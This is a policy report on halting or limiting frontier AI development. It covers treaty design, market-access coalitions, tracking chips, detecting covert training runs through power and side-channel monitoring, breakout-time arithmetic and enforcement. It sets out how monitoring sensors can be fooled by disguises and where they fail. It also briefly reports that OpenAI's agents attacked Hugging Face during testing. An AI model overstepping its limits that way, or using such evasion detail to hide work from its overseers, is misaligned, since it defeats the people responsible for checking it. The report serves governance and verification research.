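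Many people who worry about AI still doubt that governments should negotiate a treaty now, because they expect the rules to go out of date. Treaties usually take years to negotiate and amend, while a compute threshold can become too loose within months. MIRI's draft treaty would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, the Executive Council would have to approve the change. This would be much faster than amending a treaty, but two rivals would have to give an official more power than governments usually delegate.

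Definitions may be harder to fix than thresholds. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test directly. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. This rule is clear enough to enforce, but it would also cover projects that pose no such danger. Regulating risky capabilities instead would be closer to the real concern but would rely on disputed tests.

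The most immediate obstacle to a treaty is political. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Some researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review consider a treaty infeasible for now and would rather strengthen existing standards and institutions. The German group AlgorithmWatch argues that a world agreement would take years while companies carried on. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, calls in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* for governments to enforce the laws they already have and threaten executives with prison.

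Spielkamp is right that enforcement can start sooner. The EU has barely used its new powers, and the companies' break-ins gave prosecutors concrete incidents to investigate. But existing laws mostly punish harm or require reports. They would not stop a rival country from training a more dangerous model, which a treaty is meant to do.

A shorter version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that the political will does not exist yet. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as support grows. MIRI estimates that an American pause without China would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. MIRI therefore wants a text ready for when leaders change their minds. Miotti (2026), in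 *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act without waiting for another warning.

American politics may also be changing. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement. One House Democrat wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress could pass laws that prepare for a treaty, but Trump could veto them, and only the president can ratify a treaty.

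A treaty could also concentrate power. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China control over everyone's large training runs and chip access. India has long argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap between leading countries and the rest, according to The Tribune. An agreement would also create powers to monitor researchers and computing, which an authoritarian government could abuse.

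MIRI answers that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. MIRI suggests keeping the new authorities narrow and transparent, and placing them under several countries' control. This is a reasonable reply to people who expect superintelligence soon. It is less persuasive to a government that doubts this forecast, because that government would be accepting control now in return for protection from a danger it considers remote. MIRI allows for a larger Council, but the two founders would have to agree to share their vetoes.

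### Using market access instead

Other countries could act without the two leading powers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr under which countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies met common safety rules, including testing before release and independent audits. Aguirre (2026), who leads the Future of Life Institute, likewise calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* for countries to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wants licensing, and criminal liability for executives.

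Exclusion could cost a company much more than a fine. A company with annual revenue of €40 billion, a quarter of it from these countries, would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion under the AI Act but would lose €10 billion in revenue every year if it were excluded. Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention in a similar way, partly because so many countries took part.

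The AI coalition would have to be similarly broad, and its members would have to accept losing access to some of the best models. Each would be tempted to exempt its own hospitals or armed forces, especially if a neighbour kept full access. India, Japan, South Korea and Britain had not joined even the leaders' non-binding call at its launch. Trump's reaction to the Google fine suggests the United States would retaliate.

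Market rules also reach companies most easily when they want to sell something. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a check just before release would have come too late. The coalition could demand audits of how a company trains and tests all its models, including those it doesn't release. But the auditors would have to work mainly in the United States and China, and either government could refuse to let them in.

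## Checking and enforcing limits on AI

Someone has to check compliance with any limit on AI, whether it is a voluntary pause, a statute or a treaty. Inspectors need to know where AI chips are made, who receives them, what they are running, and whether anyone has undisclosed chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could learn a lot about new chips. Hidden stocks of existing chips are a harder problem, which grows as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

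### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide this work into three tasks. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip. They compare the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and ask whether each task stays feasible when an agreement has to cover smaller clusters of chips. They measure cluster size in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

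| Task | Main measures | What happens as the permitted cluster shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of new chips | Tracking from factory to data centre, limits on transfers, closing factories that inspectors cannot monitor | Remains feasible, though secret chip factories might eventually become possible |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites, electricity records, sales records, informants | Mostly works at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, poorly below that |
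| Prevent forbidden work on known chips | Inspectors, cameras, sensors, re-running declared work, cutting the power | Remains feasible but costs more, because more sites need monitoring |

The proposals pay most attention to chips that inspectors already monitor, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The other two tasks have a reliable last resort, because governments can halt chip production and inspectors can cut the power to a whole data centre. But few governments would sign an agreement that inspectors could enforce only by switching everything off. Better sensors could let permitted work continue.

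The analysis does not cover consumer graphics cards or how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Those checks may be the most difficult part politically.

### Tracking new chips

A few firms control the main steps in making advanced AI chips. The table combines the chokepoints listed by Koopmanschap and Barten with the design-software companies named in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

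| Step | Firms |
|---|---|
| Software for designing chips | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips | ASML |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC, which makes almost all of them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mainly TSMC |

Inspectors could follow each chip by its serial number from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. This resembles the uranium balance in South Africa, because inspectors would have to account for everything produced. Counting chips is easier than measuring uranium, but inspectors would also have to collect broken chips. If 2% of a million chips failed each year and nobody checked the scrap, 20,000 chips a year could go missing unnoticed.

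The effectiveness of tracking would not depend much on how many chips a violator needed, although thefts in transit would matter more if a few thousand were enough. A secret factory for frontier chips is not realistic today, because such factories are too large and complex to hide. The main limitation is that tracking covers only chips made after it starts, and about 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist.

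### Finding chips that nobody declared

The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of those chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are, and the large data centres Epoch has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips.

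Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and could fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small do not normally have large arrays of cooling towers. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

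In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The estimate that inspectors can mostly find clusters of 10,000 chips relies on this single study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the search would be harder if a state hid its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

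There are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Fifty inspection teams that each visited one site a week could make 2,600 visits a year. They could visit all the larger data centres within about six months, but would need four to twelve years for the rest. These visits would cover only buildings known to be data centres.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend tracking chips instead of data centres because they worry that a developer could combine several distant clusters of about 5,000 chips, each drawing only about 6 MW. Chips' computing power per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster with the same computing power would need only about 0.6 MW after five years.

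### Telling training from inference

If inspectors could reliably distinguish training from inference, they could enforce a ban on training new models while letting people use existing ones. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange their results before the next step. Power use rises and falls with this cycle, often about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

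A chip can report its own activity, but its operator controls the reporting software and could falsify the report. Several research groups have therefore tested sensors that an inspector could own. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of training, inference and other computing. Their software identified the type of work correctly 97% of the time, even for AI models it had not encountered.

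The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from only the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers had designed the rule for that disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would give inspectors more time.

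Inspectors can instead record the permitted work and treat anything unlike it as suspicious, so they don't have to predict how other work might be disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this method on a single chip running a small model. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds. Kimpson also partly answers four of the questions Scher and Thiergart had raised, which an inspectorate would need to settle before using the method.

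| Question | Result on one chip |
|---|---|
| Does permitted work look the same over time? | Yes over five days, but a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days |
| How often does the monitor raise a false alarm? | Once in 8.8 hours, almost all of which the chip spent idle |
| How finely must the operator describe its work? | Every type of declared work has to be in the recording, or the monitor flags it |
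| Does permitted work look different enough from hidden training? | Yes, but by a thin margin |

The most worrying failure in Kimpson's experiment was that the monitor could learn to accept training, and raise no alarm later, if an operator trained a model while inspectors were making the reference recording. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training runs they had arranged themselves. The operator in the experiment also did not adapt its disguises to the monitor, whereas a government with a large budget would.

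False alarms could overwhelm inspectors who monitor many chips. If inspectors monitored 100,000 chips separately and each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, they would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate extrapolates from a single false alarm, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

Monitoring whole buildings would reduce the number of sensors needed. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. After a day, the most effective disguise still hid 13% of runs, but it nearly doubled the compute needed for training. All the power data were simulated, and the method has not been tested in a real data centre.

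When violations are rare, an alarm from even a good monitor is weak evidence. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 law-abiding data centres and one violator using the best disguise. At the study's false-alarm rate of 0.1% over a whole run, they would expect about one false alarm and have an 87% chance of catching the violator within a day. An alarm would then be slightly more likely to be false than true, so it should lead to an inspection before any penalty is considered.

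Power meters are much worse at showing how much computing has taken place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a meter could miss. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still allow hidden work equal to the output of 5,900 chips.

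Other proposals focus on data traffic instead of power. With the algorithms of 2025, training required far more communication between chips than inference did, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests connecting chips with slow cables that permit only inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses how an operator could prove from its network traffic that it had run no undeclared work. The paper does not specify which work should be allowed.

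Slow cables may not be enough, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running a model and scoring its answers, which looks like inference. Some researchers in the field would want at least one of three stronger checks before relying on the distinction:

- Inspectors can account for more than 95% of the chips' computation as declared inference.
- They can erase the chips' memory every few minutes. At 100 kilobytes a second, a three-gigabyte model takes more than eight hours to load, so a forbidden model would never finish loading.
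- They can re-run answers so accurately that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could be something else.

The power experiments do not test any of these. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being useful as models gain more from extra computation during inference.

### Checking limits on research

Limits on research would slow the algorithmic improvements that weaken compute caps, but they are harder to verify than limits on chips. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 possible measures and identifies secret data centres as the greatest difficulty. Researchers often need only a few chips to test their ideas. About half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the computing power of eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of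 that size.

Some ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models, so researchers also need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. Inspectors could therefore examine the code for training runs on monitored clusters and reject any runs that used unfamiliar methods. A secret research group could still make discoveries but would struggle to apply them on other people's chips.

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising ways to find secret groups. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in financial cases, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families. Informants would become less useful if AI systems took over the research, because a secret project would need fewer people.

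At companies that openly do related work, AI tools could review code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets better than human inspectors would. The inspectorate would still have to trust those tools. Scher also lists monitoring researchers' computers, sting operations and polygraphs, although he notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening. He warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

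Making the research illegal might achieve more than catching people who do it. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, efficiency that had been tripling every year would grow by at most about 12% a year. Progress would probably slow less if AI systems replaced the researchers who stopped.

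### Calculating breakout time

For a limit on training, breakout time is how long a violator would need to train the forbidden model after deciding to break the rules. The calculation is simple, but the inputs are uncertain:

breakout time = preparation time + training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

Suppose the forbidden model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a government has 10,000 hidden chips. The example makes these further assumptions:

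- Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision.
- The chips communicate well enough to work as one cluster, and they run without interruption.
- The data, code and staff are ready, so preparation takes no time.
- The first attempt succeeds, and neither chips nor algorithms improve during the run.
- The violator starts from nothing, without stolen weights or help from declared chips.

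Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so training takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. The table varies the number of chips and the compute required. Its columns cover the range of training bans in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
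| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Older chips would take longer. Kimpson and colleagues give the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 A100s would take about two and a half years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Preparation and failed runs would add time, while using stolen weights could save most of the time.

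Other governments need enough time to detect the violation, confirm it and act. If each step took 60 days, the breakout time would have to be at least 180 days. For a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a violator could then have no more than about 16,000 hidden chips. For a 10²⁵ FLOP model, the limit would be about 1,600, which is far below the size that satellites can reliably find.

A cluster of 10,000 chips performs about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 180 days. Once a dangerous model needs fewer operations than that, a violator could train it within that period on a cluster that inspectors might well miss. If the requirement starts at 10²⁶ operations and efficiency triples every year, it falls below that level after about five months. If limits on research reduced the yearly efficiency gain to 12%, this would take a little over four years. Those limits could therefore make a large difference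 even if some secret research continued.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time, the time Iran would need to get enough uranium for one bomb, of at least a year. Engineers could estimate this fairly well from the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium already enriched. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI model would need, so an AI agreement would require a larger margin. Keeping a country two years away from training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would mean limiting it to about 4,000 hidden chips.

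### Responding to a breach

Technical studies of AI verification often do not cover what happens after inspectors find a breach, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that theirs does not. The response depends first on who is responsible. If a company breaks the rules against its government's wishes, that government can prosecute its managers, seize its chips or cut off its electricity.

Governments might one day also be able to slow chips down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits that could reduce a chip's AI performance by up to 80% while leaving other work largely unaffected. The researchers have tested the idea only in a simulator, and existing chips do not contain the circuits.

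A government that breaks the rules itself is much harder to deal with.

| Response | Who could apply it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and a short-notice inspection | An inspectorate, or a joint commission of the parties | The accused state delays the visit or vetoes it |
| Loss of votes or shared benefits | The other parties | A leading AI power may hardly notice |
| Loss of market access | The EU, the United States and other large markets | The accused state retaliates, and a military project has no customers to lose |
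| An end to supplies of chips and equipment | Mainly the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Trade and financial sanctions | The UN Security Council, or states acting separately | A permanent member vetoes them, or other states keep trading |
| Suspension of the agreement | Any party | The race starts again |
| Sabotage, cyberattack or bombing | States with the means | The evidence is wrong, copies survive, or a war begins |

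Private talks can settle some disputes over treaty compliance. Wasil and colleagues report that American and Russian officials resolved such disputes under START I through diplomatic channels and a confidential commission. The same approach failed when Russia stopped inspections under New START. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in 2023, but the inspections did not resume.

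The countries that host the chokepoint firms have unusual power over future supplies, but a cut-off would be too slow to stop a violator that already had enough chips. In the example above, 10,000 chips complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. The threat of a cut-off might still deter a state that wanted to keep up over many years. Suppliers would also need to agree on what to withhold. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, decides by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of using that rule to block updates to the group's control lists.

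The United Nations would find it almost impossible to sanction the United States or China, since each has a veto in the Security Council. The Iran deal avoided this problem through Security Council Resolution 2231, under which UN sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that extension of relief, so a veto could not stop sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China rejected the result. An AI agreement could include a similar procedure, but the United States and China would have to accept in advance that sanctions might apply to them.

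The usual penalty in arms control is for the other side to stop complying too. This makes sense if governments mainly fear falling behind, because they can restore the balance by building what their rival has built. If they mainly fear losing control of AI, a second project adds to the danger, so they might hesitate to suspend the agreement. A violator that expected this would be less deterred. Penalties that do not require anyone to resume training, such as cutting off trade or chip supplies, avoid this problem.

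Military force could quickly destroy a data centre, but not copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere. Using force would also require better evidence than power-meter readings. The United States invaded Iraq over weapons that no longer existed, and a similar mistake by the United States or China about the other could lead to nuclear war. Powerful states would probably find it easier to threaten small countries than each other, so the states most able to build a dangerous model would be the least exposed to this threat.

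## Choosing an instrument and the order of use

Governments can declare a moratorium within days, but they usually need years to negotiate a treaty and sometimes decades to dismantle what it bans. Some of these instruments are therefore too slow for a technology that changes quickly. Governments can also combine them, for example by suspending an activity while they write a law about it, but this works only if they have prepared much of the law in advance.

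### How long earlier restraints took

The table counts years from the first prominent warning about each technology. For recombinant DNA, that was 1973, when biologists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study its risks. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test made Japanese fishermen ill in 1954. In 1974, two chemists predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. For chemical weapons, the count starts in 1915, when Germany released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium.

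| Technology | Suspension | Binding rule in force | Completed removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1 year (1974) | 3 years (1976, for researchers with NIH money) | Nobody attempted it |
| Nuclear testing | 4 years (1958) | 9 years (1963, except for underground tests) | The complete ban is still not in force after 72 years |
| CFCs | None | 15 years (1989) | 22 years in developed countries (1996), 36 in developing ones (2010) |
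| Chemical weapons | None | 13 years for a ban on use (1928), 82 for a ban on possession (1997) | 108 years (2023, declared stocks only) |

The starting points are debatable. Measured from Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, the ban on possession took nine years and destroying the weapons took 35. Destruction took by far the longest from either starting point. The suspensions came sooner because a few scientists, or three governments, could decide on them without waiting for ratification.

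If the open letter of March 2023 counts as the first prominent warning about frontier AI, the world has gone without a general suspension for almost as long as it took to suspend nuclear testing after the first such warning. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models about three years and five months after the letter, close to the interval for recombinant DNA. Lawmakers have therefore not been much slower with AI than with these earlier technologies, although AI is changing unusually fast.

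### What a delay means for AI

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR originally found that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

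The next table shows how much longer the tasks would become during a delay if each rate continued.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 6.9 times | 17 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | about 330 times | about 5,000 times |

Suppose that when negotiations begin, the best model can do tasks that take a person one hour. After three years at the slowest rate, models could do tasks that take a person most of a working week. At the middle rate, they could do tasks that take about two months. It would be unwise to rely on the fastest rate continuing for three years, but even at the slowest, negotiators would be regulating very different models from those they began with.

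These measurements have several weaknesses. METR measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI models have about as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

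A more basic objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons. At an 80% success rate, he says, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the METR trend.

OpenAI's figures suggest that progress on real work is still fast at lower success rates. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at these success rates more than doubled in seven months. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own systems, and success varied widely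 by type of work.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The title of METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Negotiators will therefore probably disagree about how capable models are while they negotiate limits.

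### Suspending first and legislating afterwards

A common order is to declare a moratorium and write the law while it lasts. The moratorium then has to hold until the law takes effect. The suspension of radioactive dumping did so for eleven years. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed after 34 months, and the partial test ban did not enter into force until 25 months later. The scientists' pause on recombinant DNA also ended before the NIH issued its guidelines, but participants at the Asilomar conference had agreed on precautions to cover the 16 months in between.

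The move from a pause to a permanent rule can stall if a participant leaves the pause too early, usually because it fears falling behind. It can also stall if the pause lasts but negotiators never agree on a permanent rule, as happened with whaling. People who want a permanent ban may be content with an indefinite pause and so have little reason to compromise.

A cap on AI training compute would weaken during treaty negotiations, so governments would need to have most of the text written before the cap began. They could also agree on an interim rule, like the Asilomar precautions, that would apply automatically if they missed the deadline for the treaty.

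### Agreeing on a framework before the limits

The other common order begins with a framework treaty and adds strict limits in later protocols. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to cooperate on ozone research but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. States adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and by 1992 they had agreed to phase out CFCs.

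Climate negotiators used the same order with less success. They adopted a framework convention in 1992 and, in 1997, the Kyoto Protocol, which limited developed countries' emissions. The protocol did not enter into force until 2005. The United States never ratified it, and it set no limit for China.

A framework stalls when the states that matter most accept it because it requires little of them, then refuse the protocols. Substitutes for CFCs were cheap enough for states to accept a protocol, but replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive. Frontier AI is closer to fossil fuels, since governments expect it to have great economic and military value and have no close substitute for it.

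Even the ozone negotiators needed almost four years to get from a framework convention to binding limits, so a framework convention on AI would be too slow as the only response to a dangerous model. It could still set up the reporting duties and inspectorate that a later moratorium would need, so there is a case for negotiating the convention before governments agree on limits.

### How governments could lose the option

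Waiting would be less risky if governments could be sure they could act later. Barnett describes 15 developments that could take this ability away and, using his own judgement, rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chips | Operators find ways to defeat chip monitoring |
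| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods make training compute matter less | Developers learn to train across scattered clusters; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; somebody releases one that can operate and spread without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between states, or they go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states are unwilling to punish violators |

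Chips are spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales. Most computing power is still in the United States, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. The risk depends on the absolute number of chips that governments cannot find, because even a small share of a very large stock could be enough to train a dangerous model.

Training across scattered clusters would make small groups of chips more dangerous, because developers could divide one large run among sites that are each below the permitted size and connect them over the internet. Regulators could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. They could also lower the permitted cluster size, but would then have to inspect many more sites.

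These developments can reinforce each other. For instance, untracked chips make better algorithms more dangerous because someone could use both in secret. Several developments would also require more intrusive inspections, which states would be more likely to refuse.

Three of the four developments Barnett rates as reversible are political, while everything he rates as almost impossible to reverse concerns knowledge or finished models. If he is right, unfavourable politics is a poor reason to delay technical preparation, because politicians may change their minds after it is too late to contain the technology. But he may be too optimistic about reversing companies' influence, because he rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and companies that people depend on will probably remain powerful.

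Barnett also argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. This is a good reason to prepare, but it gives little guidance on when to impose a halt, since the same uncertainty exists at every date.

### Early steps and their costs

Barnett recommends several steps that would not stop AI development:

- Governments find out where existing AI chips are, act against smuggling and require new chips to prove their location in order to work.
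- They steer small customers towards renting computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.
- They keep chip-making equipment out of countries that would be unlikely to accept inspections.
- They fund research into monitoring chips.
- They require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protect employees who disclose dangers.
- The United States and China exchange information about the locations of major data centres and the abilities of their models.

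He calls the drawbacks relatively small, which is fair compared with a halt. But renting would strengthen the large cloud companies, and somebody would have the power to disable any chip that works only while it reports its location.

Export controls can also damage the diplomacy that an agreement needs. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese firms could not use them there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China threatened countermeasures. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips they could still get while China built its own supply chain. He thinks China is many years behind. If China caught up, the world would have a second source of advanced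 chips, which Barnett wants to avoid.

Chinese officials already suspect that American proposals for limits are meant to hold their country back. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024 they dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned the discussion to export controls. Former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan said they saw any such proposal "as being a trap". Chip registers that both countries kept and inspected would be easier to defend as mutual restraint than controls that only one of them imposed.

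### Two ways to be wrong

Governments could restrain AI that would have been safe, or fail to restrain AI that turns out to be catastrophic. Restraining safe AI delays its benefits, including medical ones. American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982, eight years after the scientists' letter on recombinant DNA. The scientists' seven-month pause cannot have delayed the insulin much, but a ten-year ban would probably have kept it from patients until the 1990s.

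Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on its cost, the cost of the catastrophe it might prevent, and how much it lowers the probability of that catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a five-year halt costs 2% of world output a year, or 10% of one year's output in total. If a catastrophe would cost 50 years of output, the halt is worthwhile when it lowers the probability by more than 0.2 percentage points, but if a catastrophe would cost only one year's output, the reduction has to exceed ten points.

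The halt might also create an authority that abuses its power. A 1% chance of abuse that costs ten years of output would double the halt's expected cost and both thresholds.

This reasoning favours restraint when the possible catastrophe is large enough, even if it is very unlikely. A fair objection is that it would justify stopping almost any technology that somebody can connect with human extinction. It also assumes that a halt reduces the danger, but the probability of catastrophe might rise if only the most careful developers stopped.

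Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would delay some benefits and greatly expand international authority over AI. They reply that people could keep many of the advantages of narrow AI, and that controlling dangerous models after their release would be far more intrusive. The second point is persuasive if such models are coming, but otherwise the measures would be intrusive for no benefit.

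An enforcer that decides which models may run could favour its own country's companies or use chip monitoring against political opponents. Publishing its decisions and allowing appeals to an independent court would reduce these risks. Making its powers expire unless renewed would reduce them further, but would give any state that wanted to resume the race a reason to block renewal.

Governments can usually lift a halt that proves unnecessary, though the whaling moratorium shows that they do not always do so. It is very hard for them to recall a dangerous AI model once people have copied it. This is a reason to spend money early on chip registers and monitoring, which will be useful if a halt becomes necessary. If no halt is needed, they will still have cost much less than imposing one.

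### Two scenarios

The right instrument also depends on who is willing to act. In this report, middle powers are states such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU member states, which have large markets or important suppliers but do not lead in frontier AI.

| | The United States and China want a halt after a serious incident | Only middle powers are willing |
|---|---|---|
| Use first | Matching moratoria on large training runs, which each government orders at home | Common statutes that admit AI companies to their markets only after tests and audits |
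| Use next | A short treaty on inspections and chip supply, then the removal of chips that nobody can monitor | A framework treaty with stricter protocols, open to both leading powers |
| Ready beforehand | Legal power to stop training, lists of chips and data centres, a draft treaty, a staffed incident channel | Independent evaluators, chip registers, alternative AI services, a joint response to retaliation |
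| Signs of failure | Military projects get exemptions, supposedly idle sites keep drawing power, or talks turn to export controls | Members exempt favoured companies, auditors cannot get in, or trade threats make members leave |

Neither the United States nor China is close to wanting a halt. At their meeting in November 2026, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Attitudes can change quickly after a shock, however. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived American interest in talks with China within weeks that spring. But agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to stop, so this is only weak evidence that an incident would produce a halt.

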